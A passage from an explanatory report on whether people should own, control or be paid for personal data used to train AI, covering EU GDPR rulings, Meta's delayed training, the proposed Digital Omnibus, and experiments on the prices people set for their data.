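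The claim that data is an extension of the person works best for a diary or a medical file. The proposal accepts that the claim is weaker for data that is robustly anonymous or combined with so much other data that nobody could be identified. A trained model is somewhere in between, because it is not a file on Ruth but may have learned from hers. The proposal also gives no tax rates and no estimate of what its limits would cost developers or users, so it is easier to judge as a statement of principle than as a policy.

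### Can a ban on sale leave companies with free data?

A ban on selling personal data can still let companies get it for free if it bans only the payment. Radin's category covers things that may be given away but not sold, so a company that may not buy data will ask people to give it. The comparison with kidneys fails here because a living donor must explicitly agree to give a kidney, while AI developers that train on conversations by default collect them from users who do not opt out. The developer then keeps whatever it earns from the data.

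A ban on payment has the opposite effect when people can refuse without losing anything and silence counts as refusal. In the second row of Katie and Marc's table, the platform gets no data from either of them. The default and how much people lose by saying no therefore matter more than the ban.

Heidhues and colleagues doubt that Europe would hold to that strict version. They argue that if people have no reason to agree, personalized advertising could collapse and some of the content it pays for could disappear. They think courts and regulators are more likely to find ways to let platforms carry on without real permission. Users would then have neither privacy nor payment, and the law would lose credibility. The Meta case has so far ended between these outcomes, with users offered a less intrusive free option but no payment.

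With the kind of tax that data personalism favors, a company pays for using data without anyone selling it, which removes the pressure on poor people to sell. But a tax alone, like a dividend, gives people no way to refuse the use of their data.

The question of sale often does not arise in AI training. European regulators allow developers to rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for some training on personal data, provided that people can object. A developer that uses this basis does not need Ruth's consent, so it has no reason to offer her anything for it.

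## Have privacy rights changed how developers collect training data?

A developer that relies on its legitimate interests can train on Ruth's data until she objects, while one that relied on consent would have to wait for her to agree. Developers have practical reasons to avoid consent, since a company that copies a public forum has no easy way to reach the people who wrote there, and anyone who agreed could later change her mind. But legitimate interests come with conditions, and since 2023 European regulators and consumer groups have used those conditions to delay training, narrow it and win opt-outs.

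### What a developer has to show

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta and many other American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how developers could justify using this ground. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, accepts legitimate interests as a basis for training if the developer meets three conditions:

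- Its interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
- It must need the personal data. If it could reach the same goal without such data, or with much less of it, the use is not necessary.
- Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned.

The last condition depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators may ask whether the data was public, what privacy settings the site offered, whether people had any relationship with the developer, and whether they knew their data was online. Ruth has a relationship with her chatbot company, which can tell her about training inside the app. She has none with a developer that copies the epilepsy forum, and she wrote most of her posts before chatbots like today's existed. On expectations alone, the chatbot company has the easier case, even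 though her chats are private and the forum is open to everyone.

A developer with a weak case can improve it with safeguards the law does not already require, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason. This goes beyond the GDPR's right to object, which covers only objections based on a person's particular situation.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) left national regulators to decide case by case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests can be a legal basis but had hoped for more practical answers.

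### Meta's year of delay

The Irish request grew out of a dispute with Meta. In June 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would start training AI on their content on June 26. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries, and the Irish authority asked for a delay. Meta postponed the training and, arguing that its AI assistant would be second-rate without local data, held the product back from the EU until March 2025.

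After the Board's opinion, Meta proposed a revised plan to train on adults' public posts, photos and comments, along with their conversations with its AI. It would remove some identifying details and let users object through a form. The Irish authority asked for further changes but did not forbid the plan, and it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. Training began on May 27, 2025, around a year later than planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025).

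The German consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction to stop Meta from training on users' public posts, but lost on May 23. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in adapting its assistant to regional customs, and found that no alternative, such as synthetic text, would reliably serve as well as users' data. They considered new harm to someone's job or social life unlikely because the posts were already public and findable through search engines. They also noted that users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

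The judges accepted that a model can memorize personal data and that removing it later is only partly possible. They also found that users should have expected AI training only for posts made from June 26, 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Yet they refused the injunction even for older posts. If Ruth had written in a public Facebook group for ten years, Meta could have trained on all her posts unless she objected.

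Her brother would have had no effective way to object. An individual opt-out does not address data externalities, the effects of one person's data sharing on other people. The court acknowledged that someone who appears in another person's posts is protected only if the account holder acts, and that nobody can object on behalf of a school's or club's account. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, adds that anyone in a private chat can share its messages with Meta's AI, after which Meta may train on them.

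Pesch, a law professor, thinks the court should have stopped the training. She objects that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page press release the Irish authority issued the night before the hearing. Two people who attended, one of them on the plaintiff's side, told her that the judges voiced the opposite view in court. She also points out that the GDPR does not allow companies to use health and other sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interests. Freshfields, by contrast, found the ruling convincing.

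The judges and Pesch disagree mainly about timing. The judges reasoned that courts could deal later with any harm the finished model caused, such as spreading false claims about people. Pesch replies that nobody yet knows how much personal data such models reveal, and training is hard to undo, so the company should have to provide the evidence first. The emergency procedure favored Meta on this point because Meta had to show only that its account was more likely true than not.

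Hamburg's regulator had announced urgent proceedings against Meta but dropped them after the ruling. A Dutch foundation then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training, but in August 2025 the judges dismissed the request because the foundation had waited too long. Neither court held a full trial on whether the training was lawful.

### Delays, exclusions and opt-outs elsewhere

Regulators got quicker results from other companies, mostly without a court ruling.

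| Company | What changed in Europe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after an order from the regulator | ChatGPT returned with a form for objecting to training |
| X | In 2024 it agreed not to train its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts collected between May 7 and August 1 | The Irish authority opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 |
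| LinkedIn | It left European members out when it began training by default in 2024 | It included them from November 2025, unless they opted out |
| Meta | It started 11 months late, with an objection form and some identifying details removed | It trains on adults' public posts unless they object |

Only X gave up data it had already collected, and that covered less than three months of posts. LinkedIn and Meta ended up with opt-out systems. Pesch still credits Meta with giving users more say than its rivals did, since many people on X learned from a viral post that Grok was training on their tweets. Chatbot companies that train on consumers' conversations by default also let them opt out, so an opt-out is the usual result for both posts and chats.

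An opt-out removes only the data of people who use it, and most people leave default settings alone. An objection also applies only to future training.

### Can regulators make companies delete data or models?

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos of faces from the web to build a search tool that it sells to police. France's regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete French people's data, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in Europe and denies that the GDPR applies to it, so these orders have had little practical effect. Meta and X, by contrast, have large European businesses to protect.

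The United States has no general privacy law, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as data. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. A 2022 settlement set a similar requirement for WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos and algorithms from a system that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

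None of these cases involved a large language model. A small company that has to delete a face-matching tool loses a product, but replacing a deleted leading chatbot could mean repeating a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator would probably hesitate to order such a deletion because of data from people whose posts made no measurable difference to the model.

The EDPB's opinion allows milder outcomes. If a developer trained unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether its continued use is lawful. Another company that wants to deploy the model should first check how the developer made it. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't make later use unlawful. Anonymity is a demanding standard, because the chance of extracting anyone's data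 from the model, deliberately or by accident, must be insignificant.

This rule would protect Ruth from a chatbot that repeats her medical history. It would do less to protect her right to refuse, because a developer could ignore her objection, train the model, and clean it up afterwards. The regulator could still fine the developer for the original collection, so the deterrent would depend on the size of the fine.

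### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would add a clause to the GDPR saying that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. EU governments resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed the clause in their April 2026 compromise text, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the clause was still missing in June.

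The governments had reversed their position by October 21, when they agreed on the version announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That version includes the clause as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of the existing legal ground. People would keep their right to object, and safeguards would apply to all AI uses of personal data.

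Schrems, by contrast, calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026) and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for data that people entered decades ago. He says the safeguards add nothing, since the GDPR already requires them. He is right about that, but the permission also adds little, since the EDPB and the Cologne court had already recognized it. The clause would matter most in a close case like the forum's, where a court might take it as a sign that lawmakers want training to go ahead.

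Two other provisions could affect Ruth more. The first would let developers use sensitive data only if it ended up in the training data incidentally. If they found any, they would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A crawl of the whole web that happened to include Ruth's posts might qualify, but a license for an epilepsy forum's archive would not, because the buyer would be seeking health data on purpose.

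The second concerns pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Such data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. The forum could replace its members' nicknames with codes and sell the archive to a developer, which might then owe Ruth nothing under the GDPR. Her posts are a hard case because they mention her brother and her employer, and anyone who searched the web for a sentence from the archive could find her original page.

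Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Both could be partly right, because Germany may have opposed the package without opposing the AI clause. According to Rudl, Germany's objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on repeating cookie requests.

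None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the governments. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in October, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. Until Parliament and the governments agree, the GDPR's current text applies.

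### What the GDPR did to firms in general

The best economic evidence on the GDPR covers ordinary companies, mostly in the years around May 2018, when the law took effect. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European customers with similar American ones before and after the law. Relative to the American firms, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15%, so they stored about 13% less data per unit of computing. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

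Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised a standard measure of market concentration by 17% and increased the relative shares of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

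*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger changes among 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new apps. The paper also uses a model of the app market to estimate that users' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

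Requiring companies to ask permission may also make it easier for them to track the people who give it. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used data from an intermediary that serves much of the online travel industry. The number of consumers it could observe fell by 12.5% once websites had to ask before tracking them. The remaining consumers could be tracked for longer, probably because people who had previously deleted their cookies now refused tracking instead. This made the remaining data more valuable to advertisers and offset part of the loss.

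These results may not carry over to AI developers. The law made tracking and customer records more expensive partly by requiring consent, which AI developers mostly avoid. The finding that small firms lost ground to large ones is more relevant, since documenting a balancing test costs a start-up about as much as it costs Meta.

Direct evidence on developers is much cruder. Castro (2026) reports in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that US organizations produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, Chinese organizations 15 and EU organizations three. Castro, who writes for a think tank that favors permissive rules, suggests that access to training data may be one reason for the gap. The comparison cannot separate the effect of data access from the effects of investment, computing power and talent. The GDPR also covers American companies that offer services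 in Europe, so it does not burden only European developers.

### The American approach

American law usually lets developers copy public web pages. Castro cites a case in which a federal appeals court concluded that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the main computer-hacking law, because no password protected the profiles.

California's privacy act excludes most public information, but a 2024 state law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The requirement took effect in January 2026. Ruth could learn from a summary that a developer had used personal information, but not whether it had used hers. She would learn almost nothing from this, since nearly every large collection of web text contains some personal information. AB 2013 gives her no right to object and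 does not require the developer to remove or pay for any data. The summaries may be more useful to journalists and regulators, because they can show that a developer used a type of source it had not mentioned before.

Illinois is the main exception. Its biometric privacy law requires companies to get people's informed consent before collecting scans of their faces or voices, and lets individuals sue. People whose photos Clearview had collected sued under that and similar laws. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, though much of the payment depends on Clearview going public or finding a buyer. The European fines gave the people in the photos nothing, because such fines go to the state.

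### Who gained from Europe's rules?

Users can now keep their own posts and chats out of future training for free, and Meta also removes some identifying details from its users' data. Users have received no money, because a developer that doesn't need consent has no reason to pay for it, and the people who object withhold too little data for developers to pay them to come back.

Companies with large stores of their own data did better. Meta can notify users in its apps and offer them an objection form, and those safeguards helped it win in Cologne. A start-up that wanted similar text would have to scrape it from the web, without user accounts or another easy way to notify people. The Cologne judges said such scraping would intrude much further on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not work there. The start-up would therefore have a weaker legal case for using the same kind of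 post.

Critics of strict privacy rules and critics of looser ones both expect the rules they oppose to favor large companies. Castro argues that strict rules burden start-ups with compliance costs. Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) argues that unclear rules also favor incumbents, which can treat uncertainty as a cost of doing business. Schrems argues that loosening the rules would help the companies that have already collected the most data, and that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete. Both arguments are plausible, because a change in the privacy rules does not take away a platform's existing data.

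The Digital Markets Act might have limited this advantage. It forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent, and the plaintiffs in Cologne argued that Meta did this by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The judges disagreed because Meta was not linking any one person's two accounts. Pesch thinks this reading misses the purpose of the rule, which is to stop dominant platforms from exploiting the data they have accumulated, whether or not they use it to build profiles. According to her sources, the court suggested during the hearing that Meta start with only one of the two networks, and Meta replied that this was impossible.

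## What happened when people were offered money for their data?

Developers that can train on people's data without consent have little reason to pay for it, so much of the evidence about payment comes from experiments. Researchers have made real offers for Amazon orders, Facebook accounts and personality scores, and have asked thousands of people what they would charge. The results seem contradictory, because people hand over data for a few cents or a pizza, but many want hundreds of dollars when asked to name a price.

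### Small offers that people accept

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, ran the pizza experiment that Jones and Tonetti cite, as part of the launch of a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students. The students said they cared about privacy but readily gave up private data for convenience, small rewards or reassuring information that was irrelevant to the choice. Even the random order of options on the screen influenced which wallet they picked. Researchers call this mismatch between words and behavior the privacy paradox.

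The students gave up their friends' email addresses for the pizza. *Monetisation of personal data* (2025), by France's data protection regulator, CNIL, cites research in which people asked for more money when the data also concerned their relatives. So sellers may consider some of the harm to others, though in the models of data externalities they ignore it completely.

In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) hired crowd workers who shop on Amazon and guided them through downloading five years of their own purchase records. Software on each worker's computer removed names and payment details, and the researchers then asked the worker to share the rest. They warned that they might publish the data and that someone who knew a few of the purchases might recognize the buyer. Everyone earned the same basic fee whether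 or not they agreed, and the researchers also offered some workers a bonus of 5 to 50 cents for sharing.

More than 5,000 of the 6,325 participants, about four in five, shared their purchases. Higher bonuses persuaded more people to share, and showing people the full list of purchases before they decided had a similar effect to a bonus. Even if all 6,325 had agreed at the highest rate, the bonuses would have cost about $3,160.

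An honest buyer can therefore collect a lot of data cheaply, but the buyer in this survey had advantages an AI developer would lack. It was a university, and most participants approved of researchers using purchase data, while most disapproved of government agencies doing so. The participants had also come to the survey to earn money.

Berke and colleagues then asked the people who had refused whether they would share for larger sums in the future. Increasing the bonus had six times as much effect on real decisions as on these hypothetical ones. Many published prices for personal data come from hypothetical questions, so they may understate how much a small real payment can influence people's decisions.

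### The prices people name

In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) asked 4,149 American Facebook users to state the least money they would accept for a copy of everything in their accounts, including photos and private messages.

A lottery gave participants a reason to name the lowest price they would really accept. After a participant named a price, the researchers drew a random payment. If the payment was higher than the price, the participant could upload the data and collect the payment. If it was lower, there was no sale. Suppose the least Ruth would accept is $500. Her best answer is then $500. If she says $800 and the draw is $600, she misses a sale she would have welcomed. If she says $300 and the draw is $400, she faces a sale for less than she thinks the data is worth.

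The median asking price was $750, but few people's prices were near it. Many asked for less than $250, while about a quarter wanted at least $10,000, which was close to a refusal. The researchers selected 18 people to sell their data, and 14 did. Facebook accounts in the sample were typically 12 years old, and Collis and colleagues calculate that the median price was about $6 per month of data.

Surveys about hypothetical sales give similar prices. *How much is privacy worth around the world and across platforms?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2022) asked people in the United States, Germany and four Latin American countries to choose between packages that combined money with different levels of privacy. Germans valued privacy most. According to TechRadar, German Facebook users wanted $8 a month for sharing their contact information, and Americans wanted $3.50. Across the six countries, people cared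 most about keeping their bank balances and fingerprints private.

In CNIL's December 2024 survey of 2,082 French residents, 65% said they would sell their data and 35% said they would not at any price. Among the willing sellers, the most common price range was €10 to €30 a month, and 14% wanted more than €200. CNIL compared these answers with an estimate of what data is worth to companies that advertise on Meta. At about €40 a month for each service, roughly half the people would sell and half the companies would buy.

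A price of €40 a month, or €480 a year, is far too high for any platform to pay. Heidhues and colleagues estimated that Google and Meta together earned only €67 to €100 in profit per European in 2024. CNIL expects that people would accept less in practice. According to its figures, one person in five would sell at about €4 a month, which is closer to what a platform could afford.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

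Ruth might pay a company that already has her data to stop using them, or a company that doesn't have them might pay her to hand them over. In economics, her willingness to pay is the most she would pay in the first case, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take in the second. In a simple economic model, the two should be nearly equal when the sums are small.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh in return for answering a short survey. One kind of card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link every purchase to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest chose between the two.

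| How the offer began | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| The shopper already held the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, with the $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| The shopper already held the $12 card | 9.7% |

Just over half of the shoppers who started with a card that protected their privacy refused to give up that protection for $2, but fewer than one in ten of those who started with an ordinary card would give up $2 to get it. To swap, shoppers only had to drop one card into a bin and pick up another.

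The difference is much larger in a survey of 2,416 Americans. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, report that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would want $80 a month, 16 times as much, to give access to it. For other goods, people often ask for about twice what they would pay. Respondents asked for even more when reminded that the data might include health information.

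The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing, suggested another in an email that Acquisti and colleagues quote. He thought sellers name high prices to signal that "their dignity is not for sale", and buyers name low ones because they reject the idea that they should have to pay for full privacy. A high price would then be a kind of protest, which fits the dignity framing. The quarter of Facebook users who asked for $10,000 or more may have been protesting in this way, but they may also have feared what strangers might do with their private messages.

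Under either explanation, the default changes what people will accept, and economic models usually leave this out. In Heidhues and colleagues' example, Katie would accept tracking for €20 whichever version of the service she started with. The gift card results suggest that she would ask for more if she already had the private version. She might even ask for more than the €30 a year the platform gains from tracking her, and then there would be no deal. At the mall, the starting point made a difference of 42 percentage points even though trade was almost free, contrary to the Coase theorem.

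People will sometimes pay for privacy. In an experiment on AI services that use personal data to tailor their answers, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let participants bid for a privacy label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the amount that theory recommends, and people who chose the personalized service bid more than theory predicted. The paper notes that real labels can rarely promise this much. People may pay little for privacy elsewhere partly because they doubt they would get it.

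Few people pay for privacy when they have a real choice, though many say they would. In the French survey, 31% of respondents said they would pay for online news without targeted ads, according to CNIL's *Are we ready to pay for online services without targeted advertising?* (2025). The same share would pay for generative AI without targeted ads, at an average of €6 a month. Yet the privacy group noyb found that 99.9% of people consent to tracking on European websites that make them choose between tracking and a fee, as PPC Land reported. The fee averages €3.24 a month, while publishers earn only €0.24 a month from tracking each user. At that price, someone willing to pay €1 a month to avoid tracking will still accept it, even though €1 is about four times what the publisher earns from tracking them.

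### What sellers know about the buyer

Most people don't know how much companies earn from their data. Collis and colleagues told half of their participants that Facebook expected to take in about $400 from each North American user over the next three years. They told the others that Facebook users in Illinois had each received about $400 in a legal settlement over the misuse of their data. All participants could then change the price they had set for their own data.

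More than a quarter changed the amount they asked for, and almost all of them raised it. People who had asked for less than $400 were by far the most likely to change. Of these, 55% did so after being told about the settlement and 49% after being told the revenue figure. When the researchers invited a separate group to reconsider without giving them any information, only 2% changed their amount.

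After the message, the share of people asking for $400 or more rose from 60.9% to 70.1%. Most of that increase came from people who moved to exactly $400, so a buyer offering that sum would have lost few sellers. About 40% of participants would have accepted $400 before the message and 37% after it. The share who would have accepted $399 fell from 39% to 30%. Many people seem to have taken $400 as the going rate. Collis and colleagues doubt that they were merely copying the number, because people who had asked for more did not come down to it. Information of this kind could therefore raise what sellers earn without stopping many sales, provided the buyer can afford the higher price.

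More people refuse to sell their data at any price when told that the buyer can profit from reselling it. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which 1,188 people took a 50-question personality test. Each could then sell the scores, with their name attached, to another participant for between 1 cent and $2.99. When the offer didn't mention resale, 21% refused every price. When it explained that the recipient could make money by selling the scores to a third party, about 40% refused every price, and those who still sold asked for 39 cents more.

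Participants objected more to one person profiting from their scores than to 30 people seeing them. Only 29% refused when 30 people would receive the scores and nobody mentioned resale. This is a problem for a developer that wants to buy the epilepsy forum's archive openly, since the purpose of the sale is to profit from other people's posts.

A follow-up by Collis and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They told some of the 500 participants that the buyer would use their Facebook data for research and others that it would use the data commercially, and the two groups asked for similar amounts. The results may differ because people in the resale experiment could compare offers. Each participant considered several offers one after another, and the effect was less than half as strong in their first choice. People signing up for a chatbot see only one offer, so a plain statement that the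 company profits from their data would probably deter fewer of them than the resale experiment suggests.

### Property, work, gift or right?

To compare the three framings, researchers would offer people the same sum for the same conversations, telling one group that the money was for their property, another that it was for their work, and a third that it was thanks for a gift. None of these experiments does that, so they can't show whether Ruth would charge more as an owner than as a worker, but a few come close enough to be useful.

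Nielsen (2021), in *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, adapted an older experiment about a graduate student selling a pen. In the original, everyone was willing to suggest a price if he had bought the pen from a colleague who resold pens for profit, but fewer than 80% would if the pen had been a thank-you present. In Nielsen's version, a data broker offers to buy information about the users of a successful messaging website run by a man called John. For some participants the site was for trading car parts, and for others it was for keeping in touch with college friends.

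More than 40% of participants refused to suggest a price and said the sale should not go ahead. The car-parts site's commercial setting did not make people less uneasy about the sale, and any effect it had on refusals was too small for the experiment to detect. Most people who had the option of seeing the usual price, about a cent per user, chose to look, and 40% of them still refused, so ignorance of prices was not the reason. Participants who did suggest a price typically wanted about ten times the usual one.

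In two later experiments, Nielsen (2024) found that people object to sales of data far more than to sales of an ordinary good. Nielsen suggests this is one reason why recent American state privacy laws concentrate on data sales, even though such sales matter little to most businesses. If so, the public's discomfort may be leading lawmakers to focus on the wrong practice when it comes to AI. A chatbot company that trains on its own users' conversations is not selling them, so a restriction on data sales would not apply.

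But John was selling other people's information, and the participants might have felt differently about users selling their own. The best evidence on that question is about beliefs. In Collis and colleagues' survey, people who agreed that privacy is a fundamental human right asked for more money and were less likely to change their price when they learned about the $400. People who trusted the free market to protect privacy asked for less. People who already value privacy highly are more likely to believe in a right to it, so the survey does not show that telling someone she has this right would raise her price.

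The Amazon experiment bears on Radin's concern that money can spoil a gift. Some participants were offered no bonus, so sharing their data was close to donating it to science. Bonuses increased sharing, whereas they would have reduced it if payment had offended people. This is reassuring about purchase histories that strangers collect for research, but it is weaker evidence about forum posts, which patients write for each other.

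### Would people agree to AI training without payment?

In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked people for consent to AI training but did not pay them for it. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. Some participants could choose whether to let their decisions train an AI system, and could read about how the system would use the data.

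Most people opted in, and most did not read the details. Those who did read them rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they wanted to teach the system to be fair. People who opted in without reading the details played like people who knew nothing about the training.

A decision in a game is much less private than a conversation about seizures, so the result is a poor guide to how many people would agree to share their chats. But it suggests that many people might agree without being paid if developers had to ask first, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require. It also shows that informed consent can change the data. If a developer made sure people understood what they were agreeing to, it would be training on behavior partly intended to influence the AI.

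### From experiments to marketplaces

Some schemes that pay people for data buy existing records, while others pay for new ones. Existing records require no further effort from the seller, but sellers, like data unions, have more power over information that nobody has recorded yet.

Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project campaigned for a share of the revenue from data that companies already held, and Collis and colleagues repeated their Facebook experiment with 652 of its members. The members were more likely than the public to call privacy a fundamental right and less likely to trust the market to protect it. Their median price was $1,000, a third higher than the public's, and hearing about the $400 led them to raise it about as often as it did the public. Men were overrepresented, and there were fewer Black members than in the national sample. The people who signed up to be paid for their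 data were, on the whole, more protective of it than everyone else, and they seem to see less conflict between the property and dignity framings than legal scholars do.

Dataprev, a state-owned technology company in Brazil, has launched dWallet, an initiative to help people make money from their personal data. CNIL mentions it as a sign that governments as well as start-ups are taking up the idea. CNIL points out that in Europe such a scheme could offer buyers only permission to use the data, because people there cannot waive their rights over it.

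The newest scheme comes from Verb, an American start-up that unveiled a marketplace in August 2026 where people can sell their data to businesses, including AI developers. According to International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026), users install a phone app that tracks their browsing, shopping and social media activity, then choose what to share, with whom and at what price. Verb's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described the marketplace as a way to earn money from something people have "given away for free" for decades.

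Verb mixes the two kinds of scheme. The app makes new records, but sellers do no extra work because it makes them while people go about their usual business. In that respect, it resembles Meta's logging of its employees' keystrokes, except that Verb's users choose to take part and expect payment.

Letting users set the price of their data doesn't create demand for it or stop people with similar data from undercutting one another, even if it resembles the control that Lessig wanted from a property rule. Users and companies may also start far apart on price. In the Facebook experiment, the median user wanted $750 for an account's whole history, more than Facebook expected to take in from that user in three years.

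| Offer | What the seller gave up | Existing or new? | Buyer | Payment | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berke and colleagues | Five years of Amazon purchases | Existing | University researchers | Up to $0.50, on top of a survey fee | More than 5,000 of 6,325 |
| Collis and colleagues | A whole Facebook account | Existing | University researchers | A random sum above the seller's price | 14 of the 18 selected |
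| *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* | Personality scores | New | Other participants | $0.01 to $2.99 | 79%, or about 60% when they knew of resale |
| Acquisti and colleagues | Anonymity in future purchases | New | University researchers | $2 | 48% to 90%, depending on the starting card |
| Verb | Phone activity | New | Businesses, including AI developers | Set by the seller | Open since August 2026 |

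None of the research buyers wanted the data to train an AI product. Their purchases show that ordinary people will sell their data when asked, but not that a company would find it worthwhile to buy. CNIL's figures suggest that buyers would be easy to find at €1 a month, but that only about 4% of people would sell at that price.

### Do poorer people sell more?

The clearest evidence on income comes from the Facebook experiment, in which people with higher incomes asked for more money for their data. Those with low incomes asked for as little as half what those with high incomes did, so at any given price a larger share of poor people than rich people would sell. The median asking price was $500 for Black users and $1,000 for white users, and $558 for women and $1,000 for men. These differences remained after Collis and colleagues allowed for income, education, age, Facebook use and beliefs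 about privacy.

These prices do not reflect what buyers would pay. Women asked for less, though Collis and colleagues cite evidence that data about women sells for more in online advertising. Women, Black participants and people on low incomes were more likely to raise their price after the $400 messages, which narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

Whether people who ask for less also earn less depends on how a scheme sets its prices. If a buyer offers everyone $600, a larger share of women than men will sell, but every seller gets the same amount. On a marketplace where people name their own price, those who ask for less are paid less. Two people with similar Facebook accounts could receive $500 and $1,000, and a buyer looking for the cheapest data would go to the $500 seller first. Letting people name their own price, which Verb advertises as giving them control, could therefore carry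 existing inequalities into their earnings. Collis and colleagues warn that data dividends based on individual valuations could widen inequality in the same way. An equal payment to everyone, or one price that a union negotiates for all its members, would avoid the problem.

Decisions with real money support the same conclusion, though less directly. Among the Amazon shoppers, women and people with less education were more likely to share. An AI developer that bought data cheaply would probably get too much from these groups and too little from everyone else. To correct the imbalance, it would have to offer more to the people who refused, and they are better off on average.

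The Amazon researchers worried that a bonus would put pressure on people who needed the money, so after consulting their university's ethics board they capped it at 50 cents. The cap made it unlikely that anyone would share five years of purchase data out of need, but it also meant that nobody could earn more than 50 cents for that data. This is a small example of Radin's double bind.

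## When AI developers pay for data, who gets the money?

Nearly all the money AI developers spend on existing data goes to the companies that hold it, such as publishers, photo libraries and platforms. Whether any of it reaches the people who wrote, filmed or recorded the material depends mainly on whether the company had to ask their permission before selling it.

### What developers buy

The biggest licenses cover whole archives. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that credits like OpenAI's tie the seller to the buyer, because a publisher that builds its systems around one company's models will find it expensive to switch.

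Other sellers charge by the piece. Microsoft pays $5,000 for each nonfiction book it licenses from HarperCollins. Music costs €0.30 to €2 a track, and creators' unpublished video costs $1 to $4 a minute. Freepik, a stock image library, sold about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or three cents each.

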